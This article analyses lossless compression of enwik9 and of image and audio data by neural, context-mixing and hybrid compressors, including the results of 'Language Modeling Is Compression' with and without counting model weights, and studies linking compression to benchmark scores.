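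When He submitted tufazip on 7 September 2026, it came second on the benchmark and first among programs that predict with a neural network alone. In late November, Downing counted a dozen compressors ahead of it. All of them are hybrids, which combine a neural network with the many small models of context mixing.

The two kinds of predictor are good at different things. If an article mentions a village with an unusual name, a context-mixing program stores what followed the first few letters, so it can predict the rest of the name when those letters recur, even hundreds of millions of bytes later. A neural network adjusts its weights only slightly after each symbol, so it may no longer be able to predict the name by then. But the network can better predict a sentence that has never occurred before, if it has learned from similar ones.

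cmix shows how much a second kind of predictor can add. It began as a blend of hand-written models, and Knoll added an LSTM in version 12, in November 2016. The total fell by 1.0 percent and the compression time rose by half. Knoll's lstm-compress, which uses only an LSTM, needs 174.0 MB for enwik9, far more than any version of cmix. An LSTM can be a poor compressor by itself and still improve a good one, because it makes different mistakes.

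The hybrids have also improved quickly. In Mahoney's table of 25 March 2026, nncp was still in first place and the best hybrid was cmix v21, at 108.2 MB. A dozen hybrids had beaten tufazip by November, so the best of them must have improved by more than 2.6 percent in eight months. The prize's record took about a year and a half to fall by that much, even when it was falling faster than usual.

### How much is the extra hardware worth?

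The table compares the main programs with fx2-cmix using the benchmark's scoring. The times are for compression, except for fx2-cmix, whose time is for decompression.

| Program | Predictor | Hardware | Time | Total size (bytes) | Against fx2-cmix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tufazip | Transformer with a small pretrained start | two B200 GPUs | about a week | 105,388,353 | 4.5% smaller |
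| nncp v3.2 | Transformer | one RTX 3090 GPU | 67 hours | 107,261,318 | 2.8% smaller |
| cmix v21 | context mixing and LSTM | desktop processor, 31 GB of memory | 173 hours | 108,244,767 | 1.9% smaller |
| fx2-cmix | context mixing and LSTM | one processor core, under 10 GB | 65 hours | 110,351,665 | – |
| jax-compress | LSTM | one TPU | 31 hours | 113,393,442 | 2.8% larger |

cmix v21 is the closest to a pure test of the hardware limits, since it belongs to the same family as fx2-cmix and mainly uses more memory and time. That gains 1.9 percent. Switching to a Transformer on a GPU gains another 0.9 percent, and tufazip's much larger budget adds 1.7 percent to that. Some of tufazip's gain must also come from better methods, as it appeared two years after fx2-cmix. The newest hybrids have gained more than 4.5 percent in total, though here too it is hard to separate hardware from ideas.

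These are small gains for so much computing. Hutter guesses that people could compress the file to 75 MB, and tufazip closes about a seventh of the gap between fx2-cmix and that figure. Faster chips make it practical to train a larger network, but it still has only one gigabyte of text to learn from, and anything it learned elsewhere counts toward the compressed size.

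## What did "Language Modeling Is Compression" show, and what happens when the model is counted?

Large pretrained models can compress enwik9 much further than fx2-cmix does if their weights aren't counted. The best-known measurements come from "Language Modeling Is Compression", a 2023 paper by Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Hutter. They tested two language models as compressors: DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion. Unlike nncp's weights, these models' weights stayed fixed, so the models could adapt only by using the preceding data in their context.

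### How a text model compresses pictures and sound

The three test sets are 1 GB each. One is enwik9, and another is greyscale patches of 32 by 64 pixels cut from photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection. The third is speech from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings.

A Transformer can process only a limited amount of data at once, called its context window. The researchers therefore split the data into chunks of 2,048 bytes, and the model processed each chunk without using the earlier ones. Sliding the window forward one byte at a time would have provided a full window of preceding data for each prediction, but it would have taken far too long.

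Chinchilla takes text as input, so the researchers had to convert images and audio. A greyscale pixel is one byte, with a brightness from 0 to 255, but ASCII, the basic character set, has only 128 codes. The researchers therefore halved each value, rounded down and stored the lost bit separately. A pixel of brightness 131 becomes character 65, the letter A, with a leftover bit of 1. A neighbouring pixel of brightness 133 becomes B, so a patch of clear sky might become a long run of As and Bs.

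The researchers converted audio the same way, but first they cut each sample from two bytes to one. The compression was lossless only for this coarser version of the recordings.

The leftover bits count towards the compressed size. At one bit per byte, they add 12.5 percent of the original size, however well the model predicts the rest.

The researchers also had access only to the 100 most likely next tokens, whose probabilities they rescaled to add up to 1. They found that this lost very little, but a working compressor would need a way to encode tokens outside those 100.

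### The results with and without the weights

The raw compression rate is the compressed size as a percentage of the original. The adjusted rate also counts the model's weights, at two bytes per parameter. The first four programs in the table compress each dataset as a whole, while the neural models compress it in chunks.

| Compressor | enwik9, raw | Image patches, raw | Speech, raw | enwik9, adjusted |
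| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (used by 7-Zip) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 211.3 |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion | 10.2 | 54.7 | 23.6 | 1,410.2 |
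| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla 70B compressed enwik9 to 8.3 percent of its original size, or 0.66 bits per byte. That is about 83 MB, a quarter less than fx2-cmix needs. The smallest Chinchilla needed about 113 MB, slightly more than fx2-cmix, even without counting its billion parameters.

The paper is better known for its results on images and audio. In the abstract, Delétang and colleagues report that Chinchilla 70B compressed the image patches to 43.4 percent of their original size and the speech to 16.4 percent, compared with 58.5 percent for PNG and 30.3 percent for FLAC, which are standard lossless formats for images and audio. The detailed results match the abstract for PNG and FLAC (FLAC did slightly better on chunks than on the whole set), but give 48.0 and 21.0 percent for Chinchilla.

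Both are exactly 4.6 points higher than in the abstract. This suggests that the researchers changed how they counted the size rather than rerunning the models, and the abstract may still have the old numbers. Later papers quote the higher rates. Chinchilla 70B beats PNG and FLAC at either set of rates.

Adding the weights reverses the result. Chinchilla 70B's rate on enwik9 rises to about 14,000 percent, far worse than no compression at all.

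### How much data would pay for the weights?

A model can still save as much space as its weights take up if it compresses enough data. The amount needed is the size of the weights divided by the saving per byte. Chinchilla 70B saves 14.7 percentage points over LZMA2 on enwik9, so it needs 140 GB / 0.147, or about 950 GB of similar text. It saves only 2.7 points over fx2-cmix, which compresses enwik9 to 11.0 percent of its original size, so it needs over five times as much text to make up for its weights in that comparison.

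| Model | Size of weights | Break-even with LZMA2 | Break-even with fx2-cmix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinchilla 1B | 2 GB | 17 GB | never |
| Chinchilla 7B | 14 GB | 110 GB | 1.7 TB |
| Chinchilla 70B | 140 GB | 950 GB | 5.1 TB |

These estimates assume that every program would keep its enwik9 compression rate on the extra text. That probably favors Chinchilla, because a program that learns from the file should improve as the file gets longer. But fx2-cmix would need about 38 years to compress 5.1 TB at its present speed.

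The model breaks even with PNG at about 1.3 TB of images and with FLAC at about 1.5 TB of speech. Delétang and colleagues also conclude that large models need terabytes of data before their adjusted rates become competitive. They consider that online learning takes too much compute for models of this size.

### Why the best model size depends on the file

To study smaller models, the researchers trained Transformers from scratch on enwik8 and tested them on enwik9. The largest in the main comparison has 3.2 million parameters and an adjusted rate of 17.7 percent, which is better than LZMA2 and gzip but far worse than fx2-cmix.

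A million parameters take up 2 MB, which is 0.2 percent of enwik9 but 20 percent of a 10 MB file. Going from 800,000 parameters to 3.2 million adds 4.8 MB of weights and shrinks the compressed text of enwik9 by 47 MB, so the total is much smaller with the larger model. On a 10 MB file, the added weights would equal 48 percent of the file's original size. The smaller model compresses enwik9 to about 22 percent of its original size, not counting the weights. If it compressed the 10 MB file about as well, the larger model could save at most another 22 percent or so.

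Delétang and colleagues plotted adjusted compression rates for files of different lengths. For each file, increasing the model's size lowered the adjusted rate up to a point and then raised it, and that point came at a larger size for longer files. They conclude that the amount of data puts a hard limit on the useful size of a model.

The same reasoning applies to the three Chinchilla models. At the rates above, the 1-billion-parameter model gives the smallest total for up to about 1.1 TB of text, the 7-billion model from there to about 6.6 TB, and the 70-billion model beyond that.

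(One result for the small Transformers is hard to believe. In a separate test of tokenizers, a model with 38 million parameters, trained only on enwik8, supposedly compressed enwik9 to 6.4 percent, better than Chinchilla 70B. Even if it had memorised the first tenth perfectly, it would have needed to compress the rest to 0.57 bits per byte. The figure may really be for enwik8, its own training data.)

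### Did Chinchilla adapt to images, or had it seen them before?

Chinchilla was trained on web pages, books, code and Wikipedia, so Delétang and colleagues attribute its results on images and audio to in-context learning, in which the model adapts to the patterns in a chunk as it processes the data. They found that compression improved quickly as the model processed more of a chunk, even though its weights never changed.

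"Language Modeling Is Compression" accepts that some websites might have contained images or audio encoded as text, but considers it unlikely. The paper's conversion makes recall even less plausible, because an image file stored as text on a web page would look nothing like a greyscale patch with its brightness values halved.

Chinchilla may have learned something quite simple in context, though. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so the next character is likely to match a recent one or be close to it in ASCII order. A model can use this regularity without recognising anything in the picture. The small Transformers trained on enwik8 failed to use even this regularity. They roughly doubled the size of the images and audio because they gave very low probabilities to sequences unlike Wikipedia text.

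### Were PNG and FLAC strong opponents?

Short chunks put ordinary compressors at a disadvantage. LZMA2 compresses enwik9 to 23.0 percent of its original size when given the whole file, but only to 50.0 percent when given chunks, because it can't refer back to earlier articles. To address this, the researchers also reported results for whole datasets. But the whole image dataset was still a stream of tiny patches, so PNG was never tested on complete photographs.

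In the table, LZMA2, which has no special methods for images or sound, beat PNG on images and FLAC on speech, which suggests that the data did not suit those specialised formats. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, used colour photographs of 512 by 512 pixels and kept LibriSpeech's original two-byte samples. PNG and FLAC were made for this kind of data, and both beat LZMA2 on it. PNG reached 42.6 percent against LZMA2's 54.5, and FLAC reached 53.8 percent against LZMA2's 69.9.

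Stronger formats than PNG and FLAC also exist. *Understanding is Compression* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced LMCompress, which uses a different pretrained model for each type of data. The supplement to the paper's journal version, *Lossless data compression by large models* (2025), reports that JPEG-XL compressed ImageNet photographs to 39.0 percent of their original size and WebP to 42.4 percent. Both rates are lower than Chinchilla 70B's 48.0 percent, although the comparison is rough because Chinchilla worked on greyscale patches.

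The audio comparison is cleaner because they ran DeepMind's method themselves on three collections of speech. The method came within one percentage point of OptimFROG, a slow conventional audio compressor, on all three collections, and compressed two of them better. OptimFROG took about nine minutes per collection, while the language model took around three hours.

So a model trained on text can compress sound about as well as a program designed for it, if the size of its weights isn't counted. That is remarkable, but less so than the comparison with FLAC suggests. For images, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models for Lossless Image Compression* that simply applying a language model falls short. On their project page, they report that a version adapted to predict pixels beats the best conventional and learned formats.

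Adapting the model to the data helped LMCompress too. With a 0.3-billion-parameter model trained on raw audio, it took half as long as OptimFROG and compressed one speech collection to 18.3 percent of its original size, compared with OptimFROG's 25.4 percent. Li and colleagues do not count the weights, which would take up 600 MB at two bytes per parameter. At these compression rates, the space saved over OptimFROG would equal the size of the weights after about 8.4 GB of similar speech.

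LMCompress's lead on text depends partly on how the researchers fed the data to the ordinary compressors. In the main comparison on medical abstracts, LMCompress reduced the text to 9.1 percent of its original size, while zpaq, a context-mixing program by Mahoney, reduced it to 25.1 percent. When the researchers merged all the abstracts into one file, zpaq reached 18.9 percent, which reduced LMCompress's advantage from nearly threefold to about twofold.

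### Can a small pretrained model win with its weights counted?

Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues looked for models small enough to pay for themselves on 1 GB. They trained Transformers on 165 GB of text, images, audio or mixtures of these, with the weights taking up between 0.8 and 40.3 MB. They then tested the models on data from other sources, such as Reddit posts for text. These are the best totals, in percent, with the weights included:

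| Data | Small pretrained Transformer | nncp | LZMA2 | Best specialised format tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 21.7 | 20.4 | 28.6 | – |
| Images | 28.5 | 28.1 | 54.5 | 26.0 (JPEG-XL) |
| Audio | 48.7 | 50.9 | 69.9 | 53.8 (FLAC) |

The small models beat LZMA2 everywhere and FLAC on audio. The researchers also claim in the abstract to outperform JPEG-XL, but JPEG-XL does better in their detailed results.

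nncp did better than the pretrained models on text and images, although the text model had already trained on 165 GB. On a file of this length, nncp's freedom to use a much larger network was worth slightly more than the pretraining.

The small models also failed to beat standard compressors on types of data absent from their training. Unlike Chinchilla, a small model trained only on text did not beat them on images or audio. Chinchilla's ability may therefore depend on its size, although the small models also differed from it by using raw bytes without a tokenizer.

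### How much of the enwik9 score is memory?

Hutter's worry about memorised test data applies much more to enwik9 than to the images. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that enwik9 resembles Chinchilla's training data, which included Wikipedia. Nobody can tell from the 8.3 percent score alone how much recall contributed to it.

The short chunks, by contrast, probably made Chinchilla's compression worse. They fill only about a quarter of its context window, and Scheibner and colleagues' results suggest that a longer context would have improved its predictions. The effect is probably modest, since doubling the context from 4,096 to 8,192 in the LMCompress tests lowered the rate on medical abstracts only from 9.4 to 9.1 percent.

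Greene's tests of Qwen3 largely avoid the problem, since two of the three texts were newer than the models. The full results cover three sizes of model, in bits per byte without weights:

| Text | gzip | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News from 2026 | 3.03 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Papal encyclical, May 2026 | 2.74 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| *Finnegans Wake* | 3.68 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.87 |

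Even the smallest model gets below 0.9 bits per byte on new articles, so a language model does not need to have memorised a text to compress it this well. These scores can't show how much of enwik9 Chinchilla recalled, because news and Wikipedia markup differ in difficulty. James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, published in 1939, may well be in Qwen3's training data, yet the models compress it far worse than news they cannot have seen. This suggests that training on a text does not guarantee that a model can reproduce it.

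Larger Qwen3 models, like larger Chinchilla models, need more data before their compression savings outweigh their own size. Counted at one byte per parameter, the 14-billion-parameter model would overtake zstd after about 60 GB of similar news, compared with 2.9 GB for the smallest model.

### Do better compressors score higher on benchmarks?

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 language models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. It also measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress recent web pages, code and mathematics papers, chosen to avoid text from the models' training data. All models had the same context length, and the compressed sizes did not include the models' weights.

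Average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as the number of bits fell, with a correlation of −0.93. The line predicted a model's average score with a typical error of about 3 points. The models came from different companies and had different designs, so the pattern wasn't only due to one family getting bigger. Still, both measures improve with more training, so the correlation alone cannot show that better compression causes better answers.

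How well a model compressed mathematics papers predicted its mathematical ability much better than how well it compressed web pages. Huang and colleagues left the Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because they scored above the line and showed signs of having trained on benchmark questions. Their finding covers only well-trained models that have not yet been trained to be assistants.

In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) questioned whether coding scores rise linearly as compression improves. They first applied the earlier method to newer coding models and found no clear correlation. They then used a wider range of programming languages and tasks, and briefly trained every model further so that badly formatted answers would not lower its score. This time the logarithm of the score rose linearly as the bits per character fell, with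 a correlation of −0.956.

On such a curve, each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor, so the same saving goes with a larger gain in score for better models. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier study covered only a short stretch of the curve, which looked straight. They report that the curve fits with half the error of a straight line, but one error appears to be in logarithms and the other in ordinary scores, which weakens the comparison. The relationship was also weaker for individual tasks, especially repairing faulty code, and for the database language SQL.
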